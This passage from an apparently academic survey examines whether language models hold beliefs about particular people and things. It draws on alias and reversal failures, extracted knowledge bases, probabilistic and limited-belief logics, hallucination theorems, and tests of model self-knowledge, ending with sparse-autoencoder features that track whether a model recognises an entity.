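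Wang and Sun partly solved the problem by training models to predict the representation of an entity instead of its name. Adding a memory layer, which in effect gives each name its own entry, helped further. But they warn that this layer would make learning harder where one thing has two names. It would help a model tell the two Toms apart, but not discover that Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento are the same man. The entities whose representations the models predicted directly, without names, resemble the people in Levesque's logic, each of whom has exactly one standard name. Transformers can learn to reverse facts about objects if somebody has already settled which object is which, but in ordinary text they have to work this out themselves.

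Other researchers have found that models can answer in both directions if they learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a sentence instead of always predicting the next token. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that this works only if the model is trained to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The models also seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, not as one fact. A model could therefore pass a reversal test without having the single belief about Tom and Mary that the test is supposed to detect.

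### Knowledge bases extracted from models

Researchers can also look for such failures in a large collection of a model's answers. GPTKB v1.5 is a database of about 100 million facts from GPT-4.1, built by asking the model about one subject, then about everything named in the answer, and so on. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found that only 16% of the database's statements about who is married to whom also appeared in the other direction. They then asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing statements. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, no name in 13%, and a wrong answer in the rest. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. This conclusion is too strong, since someone who can't remember whom Mary Stone married may still know that marriage works both ways.

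The database also lists many things twice, under a usual name and an alias, which inflates the number of entities by at least 2%. Ghosh and colleagues found these duplicates through statements in the database that one thing is "also known as" another. GPT-4.1 had supplied these links, but the makers of the database did not use them to merge the entries.

A similar doubt applies to facts in other languages. When a chain of facts leads from an English entry to a non-English one, it leads back to a statement in English only 22.6% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. Ghosh and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1 organises much of its non-English knowledge into separate clusters. This would make the model rather like Pierre, but the database identifies things by name, so a city's Japanese and English names start out as two entries whatever the model knows.

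*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) introduces GPTKB 2.0, a database that does not rely on names in this way. Each entry has its own identifier and a short description. When GPT-5.1 lists *Munich* among the actor Mathieu Amalric's notable works, a second model, GPT-5-mini, compares this with the existing entry for the city, finds no match, and triggers a new entry for the film. The procedure reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. It also kept apart 131,990 entities that share a name with at least one other, including 309 different faculties of law. In a smaller comparison on ancient Babylon, a database that relied on names merged several people called Zechariah and confused Paris the city with Paris the Trojan prince.

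Hu and colleagues then checked samples by hand. The procedure was right in all 100 cases where it had kept apart two things with the same name, and in 91 of 100 where it had treated two different names as belonging to one thing. They assume that language models have no built-in representation of entities, but language models did the sorting in GPTKB 2.0, and did it well when given a description and one fact. Much of the confusion between namesakes in the earlier databases therefore came from treating a name as an identity, and a tester who gives a model only a name makes the same mistake.

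### A city known only by its distances

Models can sometimes connect a new name with something they already know. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used "City 50337" as a code name for Paris and trained GPT-3.5 on statements about its distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 km away. None of the statements identified City 50337. The researchers made the distances slightly inaccurate so that the model could not match them with memorised figures. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each.

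Treutlein and colleagues then asked the models what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there, without including any distances in the prompt. The models gave answers that were right for Paris more often when asked about City 50337 than when asked about the other code names. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, though neither was reliable. When the researchers included up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been trained on them, it essentially failed. The trained models had probably worked out which city it was during training, not while answering.

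The code name began much like "Julius", connected to Paris only by a condition that the city happens to meet. But Jill can't say who Julius was, while the models could often name the city and use what they had learned about it under its usual name. The connection was still incomplete. For distant cities, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. They did worse on nearby cities and on the distance between City 50337 and Paris, which is zero. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing small distances because this training included only large ones. A model might therefore answer both that City 50337 is Paris and that it is hundreds of kilometres from Paris.

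Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the task with the smaller model Gemma 3 12B. Adjusting all its layers hardly worked, but adjusting a single middle layer had some success. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the unadjusted model's internal state wherever the code name appeared also had some success. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training steers the code name towards a representation of the city that the model already has. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, models learned the relative positions of places in a simulated city and could then work out spatial relationships that were not in their training. This result is evidence that models can combine scattered facts about new objects, but the experiment did not test whether they recognise a familiar object under a new name.

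### One belief, two beliefs or none

Pythia-12B's answers about David Guetta and Jack Back have at least three possible explanations. The model may have no belief about the man, only separate habits of continuing text that contains "David Guetta" or "Jack Back". It may have two beliefs about him, as Pierre has about London. Or it may have one belief, that he is a DJ, which the name "Jack Back" fails to retrieve, just as someone may know a lot about a former teacher but not realise who a friend means when the friend uses her married name.

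The inconsistency alone does not favour the explanation in terms of habits, because Pierre is just as inconsistent and clearly has beliefs about London. A tester can decide between the other two explanations by examining the wrong answer. If the model believes that Jack Back is an actor, it should keep saying so when she rewords the question, and its answers to related questions, such as whether to invite him to a film festival, should be consistent with that belief. If the name merely fails to retrieve the belief, the wrong answers should vary, and a hint that doesn't mention Guetta, such as the title of a Jack Back record, should sometimes bring back the right one. Pythia-12B also answered "actor" when Nishida and colleagues asked for the occupation of "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of a baseball player's name. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that "actor" is the model's usual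 guess for an unfamiliar name rather than a belief about anyone in particular.

Another test is to tell the model that Jack Back is David Guetta and ask again. Someone who held both beliefs would then notice the conflict and give one up, as Pierre would if he saw a map with both names on it. A model that went on calling Guetta a DJ and Jack Back an actor would not be treating its answers as answers about one man. A change to "DJ" is harder to interpret, because the prompt now contains the words "David Guetta" and habit alone might produce that answer. The tester therefore also needs a comparison prompt that mentions Guetta but says he is not Jack Back.

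A better test would be to train the model on a new and unguessable fact under one name, for example that Jack Back owns a lighthouse, and then ask whether David Guetta owns one. If the model has a single record of the man, the fact should be available under both names, but if it has two, the fact should be available only under "Jack Back" until the model learns that both names refer to him. The tester would also have to check that the fact has not spread to other people called Jack, since Wang and Sun's analysis implies that it might. The experiment with City 50337 showed that old knowledge about Paris became available under the new name. It did not test the reverse, which would require teaching the model something new about City 50337 and seeing whether it then believes the same about Paris.

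The results so far seem to call for different explanations for different pairs of names. Models mostly treat "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" alike, but they often seem unable to identify whom an unfamiliar alias refers to. A tester therefore has good reason to report her results separately for each name, as Dennett's view would require.

Even perfect consistency would not show that the beliefs are about a real person. Lewis gives a variant of the puzzle in which Pierre learns in France that Père Noël brings presents to all children, and in England that Father Christmas brings them only to good ones. Pierre concludes that good children get twice as many presents. A model that treats the two names as referring to the same figure could pass every test described here, correctly applying each new fact learned under one name to the other, although neither name refers to a real person.

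## How far first-order models of belief fit statistical learners

Jack Back and City 50337 would pose no problem in Levesque's logic, where every object has exactly one standard name. The logic also assumes that the same objects exist in every possible world, that the subject believes everything that follows from its beliefs, that it is always right about what it does and doesn't believe, and that belief has no degrees. Language models are statistical learners. Their dispositions come from fitting a probability distribution to data, and developers build none of these assumptions into them. So the logic's results apply to a model only as far as the model happens to meet the assumptions.

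### Checking the assumptions

Levesque's subject can never be wrong about which objects there are, because the theorist fixes them in advance. A language model has to work out from text who exists, and it makes mistakes. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three recent models whether they recognised the names of 995 famous people, and the models recognised between 93% and 99% of them. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also claimed to recognise 5.1% of the names that Wang and Song had made up for comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. Some of these claims may be true, since a made-up name can belong to somebody obscure, and Wang and Song excluded only the names of well-documented people. A tester can satisfy Levesque's assumption by idealisation if she chooses the domain herself, for instance the people listed in Wikidata, and asks only about them.

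A language model does not satisfy the assumption about standard names. Its answers about a person can change with the name used, as they did for David Guetta, and one name can belong to many people. Wang and Song's three models allowed for shared names. When a short text described someone with a famous name as, say, a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, all three followed the text and never gave the famous person's occupation. This is sensible, but it means the models treat names more as the logic treats descriptions. A standard name denotes the same person in every world, so no text could change whom it denotes.

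Logicians call a subject logically omniscient if it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Such a subject, if it knew the rules of chess, would know whether White can force a win. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, consider it inappropriate to assume logical omniscience for humans and robots, whose resources for reasoning are limited. Language models are not logically omniscient either, and they sometimes miss very short inferences. In one case, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent but could not say whose parent that person was.

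Models also fall short of full introspection. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. A model that gives a new date each time has no stable belief about the birthday. A subject with negative introspection would believe that it had none, and would decline to answer. DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, but the newer models that claim to recognise made-up names seem to make the same kind of mistake. The axioms allow no exceptions, so a model could be quite good at judging what it knows and still not satisfy them.

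Belief in Levesque's logic is all or nothing, whereas a model's outputs come with probabilities. If belief required a probability of 1, the model would believe nothing, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, which always leaves some chance that the model will dissent. (Smolin and Wilder's hidden number z is never exactly 0 or 1 either.) A lower threshold, say 95%, conflicts with logical omniscience. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so the subject believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, yet the subject is certain that one will. A tester who wants yes-or-no beliefs therefore has to either idealise by treating near-certainty as certainty or stop assuming that the subject believes what follows from its beliefs.

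### Most birds fly, and Tweety probably does

Degrees of belief are easy to confuse with statistical probabilities. "More than 90% of birds fly" describes how common flying is among birds, while "The probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" describes how confident somebody is that one particular bird flies. In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, Halpern interprets statistical statements using a probability distribution over the objects in the domain, and degrees of belief using a distribution over possible worlds. He also shows that a single logic can contain both.

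Suppose there are ten birds, one of which is Tweety, and exactly one of the ten can't fly. If we don't know which, there are ten possible worlds, one for each bird that might be flightless. The proportion of birds that fly is 9/10 in every world, but "Tweety flies" is true in only nine of them. If the worlds are equally likely, our degree of belief that Tweety flies is also 9/10. If we then learn that Tweety is the one that can't fly, our degree of belief drops to zero, but the proportion that fly is still 9/10.

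Philosophers call the step from a statistic about a class to a degree of belief about one of its members direct inference. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, trace the standard rule for it to Hans Reichenbach. In symbols, where ‖φ(x) | ψ(x)‖ₓ is the proportion of things with ψ that also have φ, the rule is

from ψ(c) and ‖φ(x) | ψ(x)‖ₓ ∈ [α, β], infer Pr(φ(c)) ∈ [α, β]

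If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and Eric has jaundice, a doctor should believe to degree 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. *Lp* (2013), which presents a logic for statistical information, applies the same reasoning to a bird called Tweety, but only if all we know about him is that he is a bird.

We usually know more than one class that an individual belongs to. Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which there are suitable statistics, so if Tweety is a penguin, we should use the figure for penguins rather than birds. But the narrowest class of all contains only Tweety, and the proportion of its members that fly is 0 or 1 depending on whether Tweety flies, which is what we were trying to find out. Two classes can also overlap without either containing the other. If hepatitis is rare at Eric's age, and the doctor has no figures for jaundiced patients of that age,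 she can't tell from Reichenbach's advice which statistic to use.

Bacchus and colleagues calculate a degree of belief instead of choosing a class. They treat all worlds with N objects as equally likely and discard those that conflict with what the agent knows. The degree of belief in a sentence is then the share of the remaining worlds where it is true, in the limit as N grows. (They read "80%" as "approximately 80%", since otherwise the number of jaundiced patients would have to be a multiple of five.) This random-worlds method gives priority to the figure for penguins without needing a separate rule. However, the method has to be given the figures. If an agent knows no statistics and has seen nine birds out of ten fly, its degree of belief that an eleventh bird flies is still one half, because that bird flies in half of the remaining worlds. A statistical learner would do better, because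 it is designed to learn from instances.

### A stranger's native language

A language model can make something like a direct inference about a person it has never read about. Suppose its training text gives the native language of 1,000 people called Matteo, of whom 900 speak Italian, 80 Spanish and 20 German, and the model has learned these proportions. A tester asks for the native language of a Matteo who doesn't appear in the text. The model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.9 and answers "Italian". The man is a native speaker of Italian, so the tester marks the answer correct.

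She has learned that the model associates the name with the language, but she has learned nothing about this Matteo beyond what his name already indicates. The model would have given the same answer about any other unknown Matteo. If she asked about 100 such strangers with the same mix of languages, a model that always gave its most probable answer would be right for 90 of them and wrong for all eight Spanish speakers and both German speakers. So a model can score 90% on factual questions about particular people while having no information about them except their names.

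We can also work out how much a correct answer should change the tester's mind. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has information about the man and that it is guessing from his name. If it has information, it will certainly say "Italian". If it is guessing, and draws its answer from its probabilities, it will say "Italian" 90% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the correct answer raises the probability that the model has information about him from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the probability stays at 50%. But suppose the man is one of the German speakers and the model says "German". A guess drawn from its probabilities would be "German" only 2% of the time, so the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.02), or about 98%. People who don't fit their names therefore make much better test cases.

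The model's answer about this Matteo comes from what it has learned about Matteos in general, so its position is much like that of Ralph, who believes that the shortest spy is a spy without knowing who that is. A latitudinarian could still say that the model has a belief about this Matteo, but Kaplan and Lewis would not, because nothing in the training text links the model to him.

### Separating recall from guesswork

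*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports guesses of this kind by BERT, an early language model. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, and Albanian for Orane Demazis, another French-speaking actor. To see how much such guesses had raised BERT's score on a standard set of factual questions, Poerner and colleagues first removed questions whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. The score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in, and removed the question if the right answer was among its top three. The score fell to 20.2%. Personal names therefore explain only a small part of the overall drop, although the second step removed 58% of the questions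 about native languages.

Poerner and colleagues also replaced each name with a vector that stood for a single Wikipedia entry. With these vectors, BERT's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% when they removed the easy questions, and it answered "French" for Ceccaldi and Demazis as well. Such a vector is rather like a standard name, because it belongs to one thing and has no spelling that could hint at the answer. But it also carries information from the text of Wikipedia, so it is more than a label.

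*Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, a 2024 paper, lists facts it classes as "absent yet predictable". Examples include the native languages of Jean-Baptiste Say and Pierre Blanchar, which one could guess from their names. Another is that Hamidou Benmassoud's native language is French, which is much harder to guess from his name.

A model that gives the same answer to several rewordings of a question may still be guessing from a name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as confident if it was among a model's top three for at least five rewordings of a question. They then asked three older models about invented people, whom the models could not have read about, and still got more than 8,000 confident answers from each. These answers came from cues such as the sound of a name. The MASK benchmark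 could count such guesses as beliefs, because they are consistent. Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to the model GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 of its correct answers probably relied on such cues, and that 365 concerned things too obscure for the model to have memorised.

Scores on multiple-choice tests depend heavily on the wrong options. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small English model and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence naming the subject of any of their questions. They then tested it in Persian on facts it got right in English. When they chose the wrong options at random, the model got 55.2% of the facts with Persian subjects right. When the wrong options were similar to the right one, such as other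 large Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian, it got 25.0% right, barely above the 20% expected from chance, though the 25.0% figure rests on only about 24 facts. For subjects with no special link to Iran, the fall was smaller, from 48.7% to 41.5%.

Wang and Song's experiment separates recall from guessing more cleanly. For each famous name, they used one comparison name with the same first name and another with the same surname, and put all three into the same short texts. One text said only that the person liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. The models had to give the person's occupation as far as the text revealed it, or reply that they could not determine it. When the name was Sheryl Crow, GPT-5.6 Luna chose "entertainment". It gave the famous person's occupation for 17.0% of the famous names, but never for the comparison names, so these answers depended on the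 whole name rather than the sort of name it was. All three models often inferred gender, however, from both famous and made-up names. The other two models always correctly replied that they could not determine the occupation, so their answers don't show what they would have recalled.

A tester can also limit credit to facts the model could not have guessed. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* counts a model as recognising someone only if it states at least one specific, correct fact that does not follow from the short description in the question.

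### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about how often language models get certain kinds of facts wrong. Their main example is birthdays, which are hard to guess from a name. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population is missing from a sample. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which are the only ones of their species on her list. The chance that her next bird will belong to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text from the same source will be ones that weren't in the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model, which has only been trained to fit the text, to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

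They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of examples whose question appears only once with an answer other than "I don't know". min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are about 0.5 percentage points each, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With the same singleton rate but only 10,000 examples, the square-root term is about 90 percentage points, so the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

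The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the training text and the model's output contain answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining should make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. Without this term the theorem would be false, since a model can avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything. Later training can make a model give this reply more often, so Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. They add that most benchmarks discourage the reply by giving it no credit.

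The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer besides "I don't know", chosen at random and independently of all other answers. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the original version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That version has no questions and no "I don't know". The model produces documents, each with at most one fact, and the claims it has not seen are on average equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no such bound for systematic facts like sums, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

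Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that a "fact" in the original version is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. They also show that bad calibration alone doesn't let a model avoid errors. Under similar assumptions, a model that assigns any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, assign some to false ones.

Native languages don't satisfy these assumptions. A model that has read nothing about a particular Matteo can still infer from his name that he is more likely to speak Italian than Finnish. The theorem covers facts that such generalisations don't help predict, and for these facts a right answer is the best evidence that the model has information about the particular person. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the tester again starts at 50%, a right answer raises the probability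 that the model has information about the person to about 99.7%.

But the theorem makes much the same simplification about names as Levesque's logic. "When was Pelé born?" and "When was Edson Arantes do Nascimento born?" have the same answer, so the answers are not independent. Kalai and colleagues allow only one way to write each fact, which in effect gives each person one name. They expect more errors without this restriction. So if a model gives the correct birthday, that is strong evidence that it has the information under the name in the question, but not strong evidence that it has the same information under another name.

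### Relaxing the logic

Several logicians have tried to make Levesque's subject more realistic. Belle and colleagues let the subject combine certainties with probabilities. If all it believes is that p or q is certainly true and that p is true with probability 0.7, it also believes with probability 0.3 that q is true and p is not. This inference depends on the subject believing nothing else, just as the inference about Tweety depends on our knowing only that Tweety is a bird. Levesque's logic is the special case in which every probability is 1.

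This logic has only one of Halpern's two kinds of probability, the kind that applies to possible worlds. It can't directly state that 90% of people called Matteo speak Italian, so it can't describe the step from that statistic to a belief about one of them. It also can't represent a learner that treats infinitely many unknown Matteos as independent cases, each with a 0.9 chance of speaking Italian. Each possible world specifies whether each of them speaks Italian, so its probability is at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × …, which is zero. Belle and colleagues define the probability of a sentence by adding up the weights of single worlds, so every sentence would have probability zero. The logic could represent this learner if the number of Matteos were finite.

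The other assumptions still apply. The subject gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, and if it believes α with probability r, it is certain that it does. The standard names form a fixed, infinite domain.

Logics of limited belief give up logical omniscience instead. Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, sorts beliefs into levels according to how much reasoning they take. Suppose a subject knows that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that whoever is Sally's father is rich. It follows that Frank is rich or Fred is rich, but at level 0 the subject doesn't believe this. At level 1, it may pick one unknown, here the identity of Sally's father, and go through the possibilities:

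- If he is Frank, then Frank is rich.
- If he is Fred, then Fred is rich.
- If he is anyone else, this contradicts what the subject knows.

So at level 1 it believes that one of the two is rich. Each further level allows one more split into cases. In Schwering's experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper, low levels were often enough.

Chen and colleagues worked out how long reasoning takes in the language without quantifiers. At any fixed level, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the level can vary with the problem, the task becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than reasoning without any limit. This is because a subject with few splits has to find the best order in which to use them.

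The levels don't match the way language models fail. Suppose a subject knows that Tom's wife is Mary, and that a woman's husband is the man whose wife she is. Schwering's subject believes even at level 0 that Mary's husband is Tom, because the inference needs no split into cases. A language model can miss this inference and still solve puzzles that need several splits. Schwering's subject also keeps all its old beliefs when it moves up a level, whereas a language model that reasons for longer may give up beliefs it held earlier. Schwering's logic, too, has a fixed universe of standard names.

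Neither approach explains how a subject gets its knowledge from data. Leslie Valiant's PAC ("probably approximately correct") semantics is an attempt to do so, and Vaishak Belle and Brendan Juba extended it to first-order logic in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019). The learner receives examples, each a partial description of a world drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It aims to accept sentences that are true in nearly all such worlds, not only those true in every one. If the descriptions were complete, about 740 examples would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often a sentence is true.

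On this approach, conclusions become less reliable as the number of premises grows. A conclusion that follows from ten premises, each true in 99% of worlds, is true in at least 90% of them. With 100 such premises the guarantee falls to zero, which is the right result for the lottery. This suits a statistical learner much better than logical omniscience does. But the examples must always use the same name for the same object, so before newspapers could serve as examples, somebody would have to work out that articles about Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento concern the same man.

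### A useful idealisation or the wrong model?

The best argument for using the logic anyway is that some of its unrealistic assumptions describe a limit that real subjects can approach. Chen and colleagues prove that, without quantifiers and with a finite knowledge base, there is always a level high enough for the limited subject to believe exactly what follows from its knowledge. Such a subject therefore becomes logically omniscient if it has enough time. Certainty is similarly the upper limit of degrees of belief. The logic can even describe some behaviour that looks inconsistent. If we treat names as descriptions, a model that calls David Guetta a DJ and Jack Back, his alias, an actor can be described as believing that they are two different people.

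A first-order model of belief can't describe every failure with a set of possible worlds. If a language model believes that Tom's wife is Mary but not that Mary's husband is Tom, no such set fits its beliefs, because the second is true in every world where the first is. We can keep the logic only by denying that the language model has the first belief, or by saying that it has the second but can't retrieve it. Either might be right, but the logic gives us no reason to choose between them.

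The assumptions about objects are a more serious problem. All three ways of relaxing the logic keep a fixed domain and names that always denote the same thing. More training can make a model better at telling when two names belong to one person, but it doesn't give the model a name whose reference it could never doubt. A tester who treats "Pelé" as a standard name has assumed that the model organises its information by person rather than by name, which is part of what her test was supposed to show. The logic is therefore a reasonable idealisation of how a model draws conclusions, but a poor guide to whether its beliefs are about particular things.

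Even so, its negative results hold without the idealisation. Ada and Wanda show that factual answers can fail to settle what a subject believes even when the subject reasons perfectly. Dropping the assumptions allows more kinds of subject and excludes none, so the answers cannot settle more than they did before. The positive result, that factual answers are enough in a language without quantifiers, is more fragile because it assumes that the subject is right about its own beliefs. A model that gives three different birthdays after being told to answer only if it knows does not meet that assumption. To find out what it believes about its own knowledge, a tester would have to ask it.

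## Questions about the model's own knowledge, and evidence from its internal states

A self-knowledge question is useful only if the answer depends on what the subject knows, as Wanda's did when the tester asked about unidentified spies. The tester can't assume this of a language model. If she asks a model whether there are footballers it has never heard of, it will probably say yes, because it learned to talk from what people wrote and nearly everyone would say yes. The answer would be true, but it might only imitate how people talk. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the view that models' apparent self-knowledge in general is a by-product of patterns in their training data. To tell whether a model is reporting its own knowledge or imitating people, the tester has to keep the question the same and check whether the answer changes with what the model knows.

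### Answers that would fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and asked each model to predict its own behaviour. Even when a model could see the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what it did. As a control, they asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general", and its answers predicted its own behaviour just as well (0.28). Other models' predictions about themselves predicted that model's behaviour at least as well (0.35). The models seem to have a theory of how AI assistants behave, which they apply to themselves. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than much smaller ones.

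Claims about knowledge raise the same problem, because mostly the same subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that at most about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's scores across subjects is specific to that model. A model can therefore estimate its chance of being right from how hard a question looks, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* warns that lower confidence on hard questions need not reflect self-knowledge. Similarly, according to *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, models' reports of which entities they know follow how prominent an entity is in text generally, not what the particular model can recall.

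Comparing a model with its peers helps to separate the two. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. In one version of the test, both models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and the same was true of Llama's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from internal states. At first, the model's own states were also no better than another model's, but the models usually agreed on the answers. When they disagreed, a model's own states predicted its correctness better for facts, though not for mathematics. So a model seems to have some private information about which facts it can recall.

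The model may not be able to put this information into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests models with a game instead of asking them what they know. In the game, the model either answers a question or delegates it. Most models' choices matched how uncertain they had earlier been about the question, even after allowing for surface features of the wording. Models can also report what they know but fail to act on it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that seven weak models were right 73.8% of the time when they had to say whether they knew what a container held, but acted correctly less than half the time when success depended on that knowledge.

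### Words that a model has but cannot produce

"Is there a member of this group whose name you do not know?" is a harder question than it looks, because a model can fail to produce a name it knows. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with ordinary words. They gave six models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, and counted a word as failed if the model did not produce it in 21 attempts. The models could still pick most of the failed words out of four options. For example, when given a definition of the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time, but it chose the correct word, "unilateralism", when it saw the options. When the researchers told it that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 tries.

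Across all the English failures, 20 more tries recovered 11.2% of the words without a hint and 61.6% with the right first letter. In Chinese, where the hint was the first character, 20 more tries recovered 4.5% without a hint and 34.3% with the right one. A wrong hint made the results worse in both languages. The hint may have helped the models search for a word that fitted, rather than finish retrieving one they had already half retrieved. Xia and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations.

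The models' own reports were much less informative. They could reply that they felt they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, but they were about equally likely to say this for words they could recognise and words they couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference). In a wider comparison on the English words, Mistral-7B gave this reply 1,468 times and Gemma-3-27B four times, although they differed far less in how many words they failed to produce but could recognise. The models' stated confidence before trying predicted success no better than chance. A measure of how much their 20 answers varied predicted it better.

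Xia and colleagues left out proper names, and a comparable hint recovered only 2% of 300 items that were not about words, so the result may not carry over to people's names. Still, a model's reply that it doesn't know someone's name is only weak evidence that it lacks the name.

### Knowing when a list is complete

To answer the question about a group, a model also needs to know where its knowledge of the group ends. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on the diaries of up to 64,000 invented people, each with between one and eight entries. For 90% of the diarists, the training also included a request to recall all of that person's entries, followed by the right answer. Prato and colleagues then made the same request about other diarists and accepted an answer only if it contained every entry and nothing else. Small models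 recalled an apparently random number of entries. With enough diarists to learn from, larger models became much better at recalling exactly the right number. (The largest had about three billion parameters, which is small by current standards.)

The model couldn't infer from general knowledge how many entries Tom wrote, so imitation cannot explain this success. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a belief about Tom's diary from a belief about the model's own knowledge, because the model was trained on every entry. If Tom wrote four entries, the model was also trained on four.

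To test whether a model's answer depends on its own knowledge, a tester could train one model on texts which state that an invented club has eight members but name only seven, and another on texts that name all eight. She would then ask each model whether the club has a member whose name it does not know. If, over many such clubs, only the model given seven names answers yes, its answer does depend on its own knowledge. Because the club is small, she could also check the answer by asking two factual questions, how many members the club has and who they are.

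### Features that respond to familiar names

Instead of asking a model whether it knows someone, a researcher can look for signs of recognition inside it. At each layer of its network, a model represents each token by a long list of numbers, x. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite x as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed stock:

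x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, and the number aⱼ measures how active it is. For any one token, nearly all the aⱼ are zero.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a family of small models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often known and unknown names activated each feature. One feature responded almost exclusively to known names, including LeBron James and San Francisco, and did so for all four kinds of entity. Another responded to unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player.

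To test whether the model uses these features, they replaced x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. They did this at the end of the name and in the tokens that close the user's message. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Preventing the network from writing in that direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The features seem to work by controlling attention. Later parts of the network normally fetch facts from the position of the name, and the unknown-name feature makes them attend less to that position.

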